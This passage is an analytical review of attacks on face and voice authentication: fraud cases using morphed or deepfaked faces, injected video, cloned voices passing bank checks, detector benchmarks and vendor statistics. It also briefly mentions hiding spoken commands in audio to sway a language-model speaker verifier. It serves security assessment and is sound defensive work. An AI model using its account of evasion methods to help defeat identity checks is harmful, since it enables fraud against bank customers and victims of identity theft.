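ISO and IEC are preparing an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. Under an early draft, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the test result depends on which vulnerabilities the testers find and exploit and on how they rate the attacks. In security testing, such ratings usually reflect the time, skill, knowledge and equipment an attack requires. This approach suits injection better than measuring the percentage of attacks that succeed, because an attacker who has found a reliable way around the camera may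 succeed nearly every time. But it also makes the result depend heavily on how skilled the testers are and how long they work.

The *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer's Guide* (Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence, 2026) describes both the technology and its testing as "still maturing". It adds that products are hard to compare because vendors use different terms and focus on different attacks.

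### Why a passed test says little about new attacks

A false match rate measured on many strangers predicts fairly well how often other strangers will match, because people don't choose their faces to fool the system. But when a laboratory tests several types of fake, the average of their success rates predicts the success of real attacks only if attackers use the types in the same proportions as the laboratory did. An attacker who knows the results will instead use the type with the highest success rate.

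Someone may also invent a new type of attack, whose success rate *a*ₖ₊₁ could be anything from 0 to 1. More attempts with the old types would make the laboratory's estimates of *a*₁ to *a*ₖ more precise but would not limit *a*ₖ₊₁. Ngan and colleagues call the possible attack instruments an "open-ended set" that depends on attackers' effort and ingenuity and on developers' countermeasures.

A good result against known types of fake is still some evidence about new types, because a system that has learned what living faces look like may reject many kinds of fake. The detector that Firc and colleagues used did well against face-swap programs it had not trained on. But they also cite broader tests in which deepfake detectors did worse on new data and methods, and *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* lists defences against unseen and AI-generated fakes as a task for future research.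 A certificate also becomes less reliable over time, because attackers can buy the certified product and practise on it.

Authenticating the camera depends less on predicting what the next fake will look like. If the camera's hardware cryptographically signs each picture, an injected video without a valid signature fails, however realistic it is. The attacker then has to break into the device or steal its key. This works only on equipment that supports signing, so an operator who requires it will turn away customers who use an ordinary webcam. Signing also can't stop a presentation attack, because a genuine camera will sign a picture of a deepfake on a screen just as it would a picture of a living face.

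## What the fraud record shows about face checks

Laboratory tests can show that a fake face gets through, but premise 4 depends on what criminals choose to do. Evidence of their choices comes from court judgments, police statements and industry statistics. Most of it consists of recorded criminal attempts, the second-highest grade on the scale given earlier. Police have also announced several successful attempts, but only one of the cases below has ended in a reported conviction.

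### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

In June 2026 an Amsterdam court convicted a 34-year-old man who had opened 47 accounts in other people's names at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2025, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). He received 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, and must pay the bank more than €13,000.

The bank asked online applicants for a picture of an identity document and a selfie. The man got some of the documents by advertising a flat and asking would-be tenants for copies. According to Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, the court found that he had used three methods. He submitted selfies that blended his face with the face on the document, put such blends on the document itself, and pasted other photographs of the victims, taken from social media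 or a data leak, onto documents.

The blends are morphs, which can match both of the people in them, so blending only one of the two pictures can be enough.

The bank started an inquiry in May 2025 after discovering an account opened with a woman's passport and a man's selfie (Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*). Without that mismatch, the fraud might have gone on for longer. The system's acceptance of the two pictures is better evidence for premise 1 than the blends are, because a person could see that the pictures did not match, whereas a good blend might fool a clerk too.

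The record is less clear about how the pictures reached the system. Prosecutors said the man had injected false biometric data and used fake videos, but the court's reported findings describe only manipulated images. He may have bypassed a live camera check, or the procedure may simply have accepted files.

The man told the court that he had photographed himself for a job making AI videos and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and generated the images, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). In March the judges postponed their verdict and ordered an examination of when the files had arrived on his phone (Security.NL's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie*). A conviction reached after this defence and examination is much stronger evidence than a police press release.

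The damages come to only about €280 per account, but the accounts were useful mainly for receiving the proceeds of other crimes, including calls in which fraudsters pose as bank staff. The court found that several people had lost money this way. All five premises therefore held for blended photographs against this bank's check in 2025. The reports don't include the number of failed applications, so the success rate is unknown.

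### Altered identity cards in Hong Kong

Hong Kong police have published figures for both attempted and successful fraud, which is rare. In April 2025 they arrested eight people accused of using at least 21 lost identity cards in 44 applications for bank accounts. Thirty of the applications (68%) succeeded, and the group laundered more than HK$1 million (about US$129,000) as a result, the South China Morning Post reported.

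Half of the successful applications used AI to merge a scammer's face with the cardholder's. For the rest, the group replaced the photograph on the card with the scammer's own, according to a police account in the AI Incident Database, so about fifteen accounts were opened without a deepfake. In these cases, the software correctly matched the scammer's face to a photograph of the scammer. The document check failed, and a better face matcher or liveness detector would have made no difference.

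Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told the newspaper that banks "have no way to verify all Hongkongers' faces" because they don't hold the identity records. These applicants manipulated the picture that the bank compared their faces with, so the 68% is not comparable with FIDO's limit of 7%, which applies to fakes shown to the camera.

Police announced a similar case that October. A group had allegedly made 23 applications at seven banks and payment firms, and 19 (83%) succeeded. It then obtained HK$220,000 in loans and credit cards (TVB News' *Criminal syndicate forge ID cards with AI to open bank accounts* (2025)). The 22 people arrested are also suspected of laundering more than HK$190 million, but that sum is not a measure of losses from failed face checks.

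Both success rates are probably higher than the rate for such attacks in general. Police tend to find a gang through the accounts it managed to open, and only then look for its failed applications. They would be unlikely to publicize a gang that failed every time.

A 2023 Hong Kong case shows that fraudsters' success depends heavily on what they apply for. A group opened 54 accounts with identity cards stolen from at least eight people, but only four of its up to 90 loan applications succeeded, for a total of HK$200,000 (The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program*). According to Biometric Update, the group used doctored images in at least 20 loan applications, and lenders approved one, for HK$70,000. The altered faces may account for only about a third of the money in the headline. Lenders also asked for proof of income, so the low success rate doesn't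 measure the face check alone.

### Fake videos in China, Ukraine and Spain

The Chinese tax-invoice case is the best-known early example of injection. Shanghai prosecutors accused two people of getting past the face check on a State Taxation Administration platform and issuing false invoices. According to Vumetric's *Pair accused of turning photos into vids to crack tax dept* (2021), the suspects had turned high-definition photographs into videos and used a phone that fed the system these videos instead of the camera's picture. The faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, presumably to satisfy an active liveness check.

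South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives US$76.2 million (500 million yuan) as the value of the false invoices. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that the pair "netted" that sum, a much larger claim because it treats the full invoice value as profit. The English-language reports all go back to one article in the state-run Xinhua Daily Telegraph, so having several of them does not strengthen the evidence. They describe an accusation and do not give the number of attempts.

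In October 2025, Ukrainian police described a larger operation in which a woman living in Poland and two accomplices allegedly opened accounts and signed contracts in the names of at least 286 people. They allegedly took out loans of more than 4 million hryvnias (a little under US$100,000) in some of those names. Головне в Україні's *DeepFake-кредити* reports that the woman laid the victims' faces over her own in short videos, which passed the banks' automated photo checks.

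The group already had the victims' stolen phone numbers, passwords and login codes, and used them to enter the victims' banking apps. It then entered the state's app for digital documents and downloaded the victims' papers. The Hong Kong gangs of 2025 altered the photographs on the identity cards they used, but the Ukrainian report mentions no changes to the victims' documents. If those documents still showed the victims' own faces, the group needed a fake face to match them.

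In Murcia, Spain, the suspect had to deceive a company's staff. Police arrested him in August 2026 on suspicion of trying to obtain digital signatures from the company, which issues electronic certificates. He had made 38 attempts in the names of more than 30 real people, appearing in the company's video checks with a forged identity card while software changed his face to match the card (Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*). During one live session, the software lagged and the false face vanished for about a second in front of the staff.

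Police have not disclosed how many attempts succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover*. The man is accused of forging official documents. The 38 attempts used more than 30 names, so at most seven reused a name. He may have switched names because he had obtained a certificate or because a name had become suspect, and the figures fit either explanation. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, he would have had an 86% chance of getting at least one certificate, but nobody outside the investigation knows whether 5% is close to the true rate.

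The headlines also slightly overstate the glitch's role. The investigation began because the company had noticed a string of suspicious requests, and the glitch then revealed the suspect's face. Fraud on this scale takes more than a video that fools the staff. Police traced more than 320 phone lines to 24 devices, and most of the lines were registered under stolen identities.

| Case | Who or what judged the face | Known attempts | Known successes | Money | Strength of the claim |
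|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABN AMRO | Bank's online system | Not reported | 47 accounts | Over €13,000 in damages to the bank, plus other victims' losses | Conviction |
| Hong Kong, April 2025 | Banks' online checks | 44 | 30 accounts | Over HK$1 million laundered | Police account |
| Hong Kong, October 2025 | Online checks at banks and payment firms | 23 | 19 accounts | HK$220,000 in loans and cards | Police account |
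| Ukraine | Automated photo check | Not reported | Accounts or contracts for at least 286 people | Over 4 million hryvnias in loans | Police account |
| Chinese tax platform | Software | Not reported | Not counted | False invoices worth 500 million yuan | Prosecutors' accusation |
| Murcia | Staff on live video | 38 | Not disclosed | None reported | Arrest |

None of these reports mentions an adversarial pattern or a master face. The criminals blended photographs, swapped faces or altered documents, and nothing suggests that they computed an input to fool a particular network. This doesn't prove that nobody does, but an applicant who can replace the photograph on an identity card has little reason to send thousands of queries to develop an adversarial pattern.

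### Using a real person instead

Another Hong Kong case illustrates an alternative to deepfakes, which is to trick real people into completing face checks. In June 2026 police arrested six people accused of running a health supplement shop as a front. Staff offered discounts to at least 41 customers, mostly elderly, then took their identity cards and photographed them, supposedly to activate a membership. The Standard's *Supplement store used as front to lure elderly into dummy account scam* reports that the suspects were using phones to take the customers through the face checks of virtual banks. The accounts were used to launder nearly HK$10 million.

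The live faces belonged to the people on the cards, so even a perfect detector of fake faces would have accepted them. When banks began to require regular face checks for large transfers, the group invited the victims back. The amount laundered is many times the damages awarded to ABN AMRO, though money laundered through accounts is not the same as a bank's own loss.

Criminals can also make far more money by using deepfakes to deceive employees. US prosecutors accuse three men of stealing about $129 million by imitating chief executives and lawyers, often with AI, and persuading staff to transfer money. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* notes that nobody had to defeat a biometric system. Statistics on "deepfake fraud" that include such cases are of little use for judging face checks.

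Several groups made the effort to fake faces and profited from it, so Premise 4 holds for some criminals. The cases don't support the stronger claim that faking faces is the most profitable way to get an account.

### Official warnings

In June 2026, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the Home Ministry, issued an advisory about deepfakes that defeat face and liveness checks. It describes fraudsters who draw people into video calls, record them blinking and turning their heads, and use the recordings to build a replica. As reported in ETV Bharat's *AI-Generated Deepfake Being Used To Bypass KYC, Facial Authentication* (2026), the advisory gives no number of attempts, successes or victims. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", the identity checks that financial firms must make.) The advisory is evidence that officials take the method seriously, but it doesn't show how often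 fraudsters have used it in India.

Interpol's 2026 African cyberthreat assessment found that AI played a part in 55% of the cybercrimes reported in Africa in 2025, and that deepfake incidents rose sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024 (Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification*). The 55% could include anything from a phishing message to a cloned voice, and neither figure measures how many face checks failed. Interpol also recommends biometric checks for everyone who registers a SIM card or opens a financial account, so it evidently considers them worthwhile despite deepfakes.

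UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, warns of "selfie injections" in its *Fraud Report 2026*. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* reports figures from the report that put payment fraud losses for 2025 at £1.28 billion but don't separate out losses from injected selfies. A reader could therefore wrongly attribute the total to this new method.

### What the vendors counted

Group-IB, a cybersecurity firm in Singapore, recorded 8,065 attempts to get past one financial institution's liveness checks between January and August 2025, or about 33 a day. All of them injected AI-generated images during loan applications, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. The figure is better than most because it has a definite place, period and method. But it doesn't show how many attempts succeeded or how many people made them, and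 one persistent person can account for many attempts, as the Murcia case shows.

A later report by the research firm Liminal and the identity company Unico links the 8,065 attempts to $347 million in verified losses (Biometric Update's *Global fraud escalation drives new wave of biometric and continuous verification*). Even if every attempt had succeeded, the average loss would be about $43,000, compared with about US$6,400 for the four loans in the 2023 Hong Kong case. The earlier account of Group-IB's paper doesn't connect the attempts to any such loss, so Liminal and Unico may have combined two unrelated statistics. Without confirmation from Group-IB or the institution, the $347 million should not be counted as a loss from failed face checks.

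The prices Group-IB reports are more useful for premise 4. Sellers charge $10 to $50 to make a deepfake image and up to $15 for a ready-made false identity, so a criminal can afford many failures. But the firm collected just over 300 advertisements for such services between 2022 and September 2025, or only about seven a month.

Entrust, which sells identity verification, says that deepfakes account for one in five biometric fraud attempts and that injection attacks rose 40% in a year (*Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise*, 2025). The one in five is a share of the fraud that Entrust identified, not of all face checks. The other four in five attempts used something else, such as a mask or a photograph of a screen.

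Deepfakes' true share of attempts could be higher or lower than their share of the fakes caught. Suppose the software catches 100 fakes, 20 of them deepfakes. If it catches half of all deepfakes and 90% of other fakes, there were about 40 deepfakes and 89 other fakes, so deepfakes made up 31% of attempts. If it is better at catching deepfakes than other fakes, their true share is below 20%. Entrust cautions that its data may not match wider trends.

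The largest percentages come from iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026), in which the company reports that injection attacks on iPhones and other Apple mobile devices rose 741% in 2025. The rise was 14% in the first half of the year and 1,151% in the second. The announcement includes no attack counts. The invented numbers in this table produce the same percentages, after rounding, if each half-year is compared with the same half of 2024.

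| Period | Attacks in 2024 | Attacks in 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 22 | 25 | 14% |
| July to December | 39 | 488 | 1,151% |
| Whole year | 61 | 513 | 741% |

iProov's announcement gives only percentages, so it fits both a few hundred attacks and half a million. Even a few hundred would be worth knowing about, because such an increase within six months suggests that somebody has found a method and is repeating it. But a few hundred attacks would not be the "industrialization" that iProov describes.

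A firm's fraud count can also rise because its detection improves, even if the number of attacks stays the same. If criminals make 1,000 attempts each year, and the firm recognises 5% of them in the first year and 40% in the second, its count rises from 50 to 400, an increase of 700%. Signing up more customers would raise the count too, unless the firm adjusts for it. Entrust says it adjusts its data for the mix of clients and industries.

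More basically, a count of blocked attempts doesn't show how many fakes got through. Suppose the institution in Group-IB's figure blocked all 8,065 of the attempts it recorded. If those were 99% of all attempts, about 81 fakes got through unnoticed. If they were 90%, about 896 did, and if they were half, 8,065 did. To find out, the institution would have to look for fakes among the applicants it accepted, for example by investigating loans on which nobody ever made a payment.

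### Who gains from alarm and who from silence

Companies that sell detection gain from making the threat look large and new, and they also hold most of the data. In April 2026, about two months before the verdict in the ABN AMRO case, iProov (2026) published a dramatic account that presented the man's guilt as a fact. The court later convicted him, so the account was right on the main point. But iProov chose a story that helps sell its products, and it would have had no such reason to publicise the supplement shop, where its products might not have helped.

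Banks have the opposite interest, because admitting that a face check failed may frighten customers, attract regulators and encourage imitators. In March the Dutch prosecutors described the case without naming the bank. Banks can also record a fraudulent account as an ordinary bad debt or a money-laundering case.

The cases that become public are also a poor sample of the criminals, because more careful ones may still have their accounts. One man paired a woman's passport with his own face, another's software lagged on camera, and the supplement shop's scheme came out because an elderly victim mentioned the discounts to relatives.

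The results that banks publish tend to be good ones. HSBC reported that none of about 20 deepfakes got past its controls in a trial organised with Hong Kong's monetary authority (Biometric Update's *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*). If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level, and HSBC's testers may not have used the methods that criminals would. A count of the fake applicants that a bank later found among its customers would be much better evidence on premise 5, but banks have little commercial reason to publish one.

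## Voice authentication and synthetic speech

A bank has less evidence when it checks a customer's voice than when it checks her face. Over the phone it gets only limited-bandwidth audio, while a face check can look for the edges of a printed photo or measure depth. Impostors can also easily find recordings of anyone who has spoken on the radio or in an online video.

Many phone systems ask every caller to say the same sentence, and check the words as well as the voice. The Australian Taxation Office chose "In Australia my voice identifies me", according to The Conversation's *You're the voice*, and several British banks use "my voice is my password". The sentence isn't secret. It protects against recordings mainly because an impostor is unlikely to have one of the victim saying it. Software that can say any typed sentence in the victim's voice removes that obstacle. If a system listens to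 free speech instead, the impostor must keep up a conversation, either by typing quickly or by using software that converts their own voice into the victim's as they talk.

### What each kind of attack needs

Replay means playing a recording of the victim. Cloned speech is new speech that a program generates in the victim's voice. Adversarial audio and master voices are the audio counterparts of adversarial examples and master faces.

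| Attack | Needed from the victim | Needed from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A recording, including the passphrase if there is one | Nothing |
| Cloned speech | Between a few seconds and half an hour of any speech | Nothing |
| Adversarial audio | Usually a recording or clone to work from | Its internals, its answers to many tries, or a similar model |
| Master voice | No recording | A similar model, and many accounts to try |

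Replay is the oldest of these attacks. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, date the first documented case to the 1990s, when researchers got past early verifiers with a recording. They consider voice clones the more mature threat today, because clones work without access to the model. Adversarial audio works well for an attacker who has full access, but it often fails when played through a loudspeaker.

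Kamel and colleagues don't list master voices among their four main kinds of attack. Like a master face, a master voice would mostly help an attacker who doesn't care which account they get into. This is harder in phone banking if callers must first give a date of birth or customer number, because the attacker needs those details for every account. A clone made from a short recording of the victim's voice is likely to work much better against a specific person.

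### Clones against a strict threshold

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured how often cloned voices get past a voice authentication system. They trained a research model, ECAPA-TDNN, on more than a million recordings and set its threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, meaning that it accepts a stranger in 1 of 10,000 attempts. They then used 20 minutes of speech from each of 25 men and 25 women who spoke Mandarin to train three open-source cloning programs. Two of the programs turn text into speech, and the other converts one person's voice into another's. Each program produced 20 minutes of fake speech per person.

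| Cloning program | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| First text-to-speech program | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Second text-to-speech program | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| Voice conversion program | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Even the least successful program's clones were accepted at over 4,000 times the nominal rate for strangers. Hong and colleagues estimate that training one of these programs on a new voice takes ten minutes to two hours, and that commercial services charge about $0.73 to $645 per voice.

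Hong and colleagues refer to commercial verification systems in their abstract, but the only verifier they describe is the research model. They don't mention playing the clones over a telephone line, which might have degraded them or hidden their flaws. They don't report how often the verifier rejected the real speakers, so readers can't tell whether customers could have tolerated the threshold.

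The 0.01% may also be a rough estimate. Hong and colleagues set the threshold on a development set. If that set consisted of the ten speakers set aside for development, it contained only 45 pairs of different people, which is very few for estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000. Still, an error in that figure wouldn't come close to explaining a gap of several thousand times.

### Why a low false match rate doesn't stop clones

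An operator sets the false match rate (FMR) from strangers' scores. A clone scores higher than a stranger because the cloning program has learned to reproduce the features that distinguish the victim's voice, and the verifier measures many of the same features. The threshold in the study was probably near 0.58, since the program that averaged 0.598 had slightly more than half of its clones accepted and the one that averaged 0.558 had slightly less than half accepted. Hong and colleagues give 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical similarity between two genuine recordings of one person, so the operator had little room to raise the threshold without rejecting genuine customers.

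In an invented example of the trade-off, each group's scores follow a bell curve. Strangers average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.129, clones average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and genuine callers average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.06.

| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Clones accepted | Genuine callers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 1 in 10,000 | 58% | 2% |
| 0.65 | 1 in 100,000 | 31% | 20% |

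The stricter threshold cuts false matches by strangers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, but it cuts the clones' success by less than half and rejects about nine times as many customers. A bank could truthfully advertise the improvement against strangers, but its customers would still have little protection from clones.

### The detector beside the verifier

The usual remedy is to add a second network, which speech researchers call a countermeasure, that detects synthetic speech regardless of whose voice it resembles. The system accepts the caller only if the speech passes both networks' checks, or if their combined score is high enough.

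Researchers usually summarise a detector's accuracy as its equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. At an EER of 3%, for example, the detector accepts 3% of fakes and rejects 3% of genuine recordings. Random guessing would give an EER of 50%.

Hong and colleagues trained five detectors on genuine and cloned speech from 30 of their 50 speakers. The best detector was built on a network pretrained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages. It had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.83% on ten new speakers whose voices were cloned with the same three programs. The other four had EERs between 1.37% and 12.43%.

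The best detector did far worse on eight newer text-to-speech systems that it had not trained on, with an equal error rate (EER) of 24.84%. It misclassified about 39 of 157 genuine clips and 42 of 169 fakes, and with so few clips the uncertainty is around seven percentage points either way. Many of the fakes came from systems that the public can hear only through demonstrations. Developers probably choose good examples for demonstrations, so an ordinary user's clones might be easier to detect.

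Using the verifier and detector together would still help. If a new program's voice clones passed the verifier 82.7% of the time and the detector 24.84% of the time, and the two results were independent, about 21% would pass both. But at that setting the detector would also reject about a quarter of genuine callers, too many for a bank to accept.

Noise also made detection less accurate. When Hong and colleagues added background noise with a tenth of the speech's power, the best detector's EER rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training with artificially degraded recordings lowered it to 2.55%. Developers can fix this weakness fairly easily by adding noise to their training data, but they can't train on clones from programs that don't exist yet.

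### What the ASVspoof contests found

Since 2015, the organisers of the ASVspoof public contests have tested detectors on synthesis methods that weren't in the entrants' training data. In 2021, for the first time, they gave entrants no training data matched to the test. The ASVspoof consortium's first account, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), called the results "extremely encouraging". A longer analysis, *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), was more mixed. Detectors coped well with telephone encoding but generalised poorly between recordings from different sources. Detectors of replayed speech could work in real rooms, but their performance wasn't robust to differences between simulated and real rooms.

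*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest, which drew 53 teams. It used recordings that nearly 2,000 volunteers made with their own microphones, and none of the 16 attacks in the final test appeared in the training data. Teams could enter with or without large networks pretrained on outside speech. The organisers later asked the top five teams in the category that allowed outside data to test their detectors on other collections, and four agreed. Each of these tests used about 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake clips.

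| Test recordings | Equal error rates of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, speech sent over networks | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6–14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the internet | 6.9–14.7% |

The 2015 fakes are much older than today's cloning programs, yet the detectors made about three times as many errors on them as on the new contest's recordings, so new synthesis methods can't be the only cause of the errors. The earlier contests used a different collection of voices, and the detectors had probably learned partly what the ASVspoof 5 recordings sounded like. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that current detectors overfit to particular datasets.

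In the contest, teams that used no outside data had the most trouble detecting speech from a program that joins snippets of recordings, a technique older than neural cloning. Speech from two recent cloning programs was the easiest for them to detect. For teams with large pre-trained networks, the snippet program was among the easiest to detect and a freely available cloning program was the hardest. A bank that tested its detector only on the newest clones could miss a weakness to older methods.

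More training data can help, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues trained one type of detector on different combinations of three ASVspoof collections and tested it on 14 sets of recordings. The best combination used two collections and gave an average equal error rate of 11.03%. Adding the third raised it to 11.74%.

In one exception to this pattern, a detector that Hong and colleagues trained on Mandarin clones had EERs of only 3.48% and 4.59% on the English recordings from ASVspoof 2021, far lower than the four contest detectors had on parts of the same collections. The researchers credit the multilingual network they built it on, but several contest teams also used large pre-trained networks. The difference suggests that results on an unfamiliar dataset depend heavily on the details of training, and that one good result is weak evidence of how a detector will do on the next dataset.

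### What the equal error rate leaves out

An EER assumes that someone has found the threshold where the two errors are equal, which requires knowing which test recordings were fake. A bank has to choose its threshold beforehand. Wang and colleagues therefore ranked detectors by a cost instead:

cost = 1.90 × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The weight of 1.90 reflects assumptions about how serious each type of error is and how common fakes are. Wang and colleagues calculated the weighted error twice, once at the best possible threshold and once at a threshold fixed in advance. In the category with outside data, the detector that best separated real from fake speech gave every recording the same verdict at the fixed threshold, because its scores ran from 0 to 1 and the threshold assumed a different scale. A simple conversion of the scores largely solved the problem,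 so the fault was in how the detector was set up, not in what it had learned. A bank using the detector with this fault would still get the same verdict on every recording until somebody noticed.

In a second track, designed to resemble telephone calls, teams had to both verify the speaker and reject fakes. More than half of the systems that used no outside data did better than the organisers' verifier without a detector. The rest did not, so adding a detector doesn't guarantee an improvement. The best teams generally focused on detection, and most of them combined several detectors with a single verifier.

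### Adversarial audio

If a bank uses a detector for synthetic speech, an attacker has a reason to do more than clone the victim's voice. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) describes what it calls the first practical adversarial attack on such detectors. Without knowing the target's internals, the researchers produced speech in the victim's voice that fooled both machines and listeners. Their scenarios included a smartphone app and a telephone conversation. This work was the forerunner of *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, which Kassis and Hengartner presented in 2023 and later researchers treat as a standard reference. For example, *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) cites it and describes another black-box attack on verifiers and detectors.

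The latest ASVspoof contest included adversarial audio for the first time, in seven of its 16 attacks. Among teams that used no outside data, a filter designed to fool detectors made one cloning program's output substantially harder to catch. Large pre-trained networks greatly narrowed the gap, though adversarial attacks generally remained harder to detect than plain clones. The organisers prepared the recordings in advance, so the contest tested whether these attacks transfer to unfamiliar detectors. An attacker who could query the detector and adjust the audio might do better.

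The success reported in 2021 over a telephone call is hard to reconcile with Kamel and colleagues' view that adversarial audio often fails over the air. The difference may be partly because a caller can feed sound directly into a call, without playing it through a loudspeaker in a room. Either way, premise 4 looks weak here, because calculated changes to the audio are worth the trouble only if plain voice clones fail, and reporters have found several phone lines where plain clones worked.

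Kamel and colleagues also describe a newer type of verifier in which a language model judges the speaker from audio and written instructions. An attacker might hide spoken commands in the audio to change its judgement. Researchers have only begun to study this attack, and it wouldn't affect a bank that only compares voice templates.

### Reporters who called their own banks

In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a writer for VICE, used an AI clone of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that he gave a free online service five minutes of his speech and had to make some adjustments before the clone worked. The bank asked for his date of birth before asking for the passphrase, according to the extract from his article in Slashdot's *I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*.

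A month later, a Guardian Australia journalist used four minutes of audio and a customer reference number to enter their own account at Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency. Slashdot's *AI Fools Voice Recognition Used To Verify Identity By Australian Tax Office* names the tax office instead, but its headline may still be right in substance because both agencies used a product from the same supplier, Nuance (Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*).

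The best-described test is from November 2024. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl reports that an expert cloned her voice from a radio interview for the BBC and that the clone passed the voice checks at Santander and Halifax. She first played it through studio speakers, then succeeded again at home with an ordinary tablet, so sound quality mattered little. Halifax belongs to the same banking group as Lloyds, where Cox had gained access 21 months earlier. The two banks may not have used the same software, but the publicity had evidently not led Halifax to stop using voice authentication.

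Devlin (2024), in *Voice Cloning Tech Is Breaking Customer Authentication Systems*, took this as a sign that cloning was defeating the systems of several British banks. Vahl had tested only two banks' systems, with a handful of calls. None of these reporters measured a success rate.

The reporters also had information or access that a criminal would have to acquire. Cox knew his date of birth, the Australian journalist knew the customer number, and Vahl called from her registered phone. Vahl says a thief would need to steal the phone and keep it unlocked, which she considers quite possible in a snatch theft. A birth date is easier to get than an unlocked phone. The tests therefore support premises 1 to 3 for voice clones used against these phone lines by callers who already have the other details.

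Getting past the voice check didn't necessarily give full control of the account. In a later test, a reporter named Hoover used an artificial voice to learn her balance but failed to change her PIN or email address (AlterNet's *'A tactic scammers are increasingly adopting'*). It isn't clear that her bank checked voiceprints at all. But even a balance or a list of payments can be useful to a criminal. Vahl mentions a woman who trusted a caller claiming to be from her bank because he knew about her transactions.

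### How institutions responded

Santander told Vahl that it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID and that the method was safer than asking customers for things they know. Halifax made the same comparison and called voice ID an optional measure. The comparison is fair, since criminals can buy leaked birth dates and passwords, while cloning a voice takes some effort for each victim. Santander's claim about fraud is weaker, because a successful clone looks like an ordinary login in the bank's records.

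Both banks were keeping the method when they replied, and VietinBank in Vietnam has since introduced voice checks in its call centre. Soha's *Tin vui cho hàng triệu người dùng của một ngân hàng* reports that the system identifies customers within the first seconds of a call and keeps checking the voice until the end. The bank says nobody can copy a voice exactly. Even if that is true, a clone only has to be similar enough to score above the threshold. Continuous checking does make an attack harder, because the impostor has to sustain the false voice for the whole call instead of playing one prepared sentence.

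NIST's guideline for US federal agencies rules out voice comparison. Russia's state services portal doesn't allow login by voice, according to a T-Bank official quoted in Mail.ru's *Мошенники запугивают кражей биометрии и предлагают перевод на свой счёт*.

### Cloned voices that deceive people

Criminals have stolen large sums with cloned voices, but in the best-known cases they did it by deceiving people. Kamel and colleagues list a British energy executive who sent €220,000 to fraudsters in 2019, a fraud of about $35 million against a bank in the United Arab Emirates in 2020, and an employee of the engineering firm Arup who transferred $25 million after a fake video call in 2024. They conclude that weaknesses in voice authentication already allow large-scale fraud, but none of the three cases, as they describe them, involved a machine that checked a voiceprint. Nor did the fraud against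 a Swiss businessman who lost several million francs after two weeks of calls from a supposed business partner (Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions*).

These cases show that criminals can make convincing clones and think them worth making. They aren't evidence of how often a verifier accepts one, because human listeners and neural networks respond to different features of the sound. The criminals also had less reason to attack a verifier if an employee who controlled the money would send it to them.

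There is much less evidence of criminals defeating voiceprints. Age UK's *AI scams* warns that fraudsters can use a snippet of someone's voice to get past phone-banking checks, but it cites no documented case. To confirm a case, a bank would have to link a recorded call to both a cloned voice and a loss, and then publish the finding.

Some criminals profit from the fear of such break-ins without attempting one. T-Bank describes callers who get a victim talking, then call back claiming to be from a fictitious "digital security centre". They say that somebody recorded the earlier call, cloned the victim's voice and used it to log in to the state services portal. Others, posing as the bank or the police, then persuade the victim to move their savings to a "protected" account that belongs to the fraudsters.

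## Classifiers that screen images and text

Someone posting a prohibited picture only needs the filter to classify it as allowed, while an impersonator trying to pass face or voice authentication has to match a particular person and usually gets few tries. The person posting can try many versions of the picture, and often doesn't need any particular picture to get through. For example, a spammer with a thousand pictures can post the ones that pass and discard the rest.

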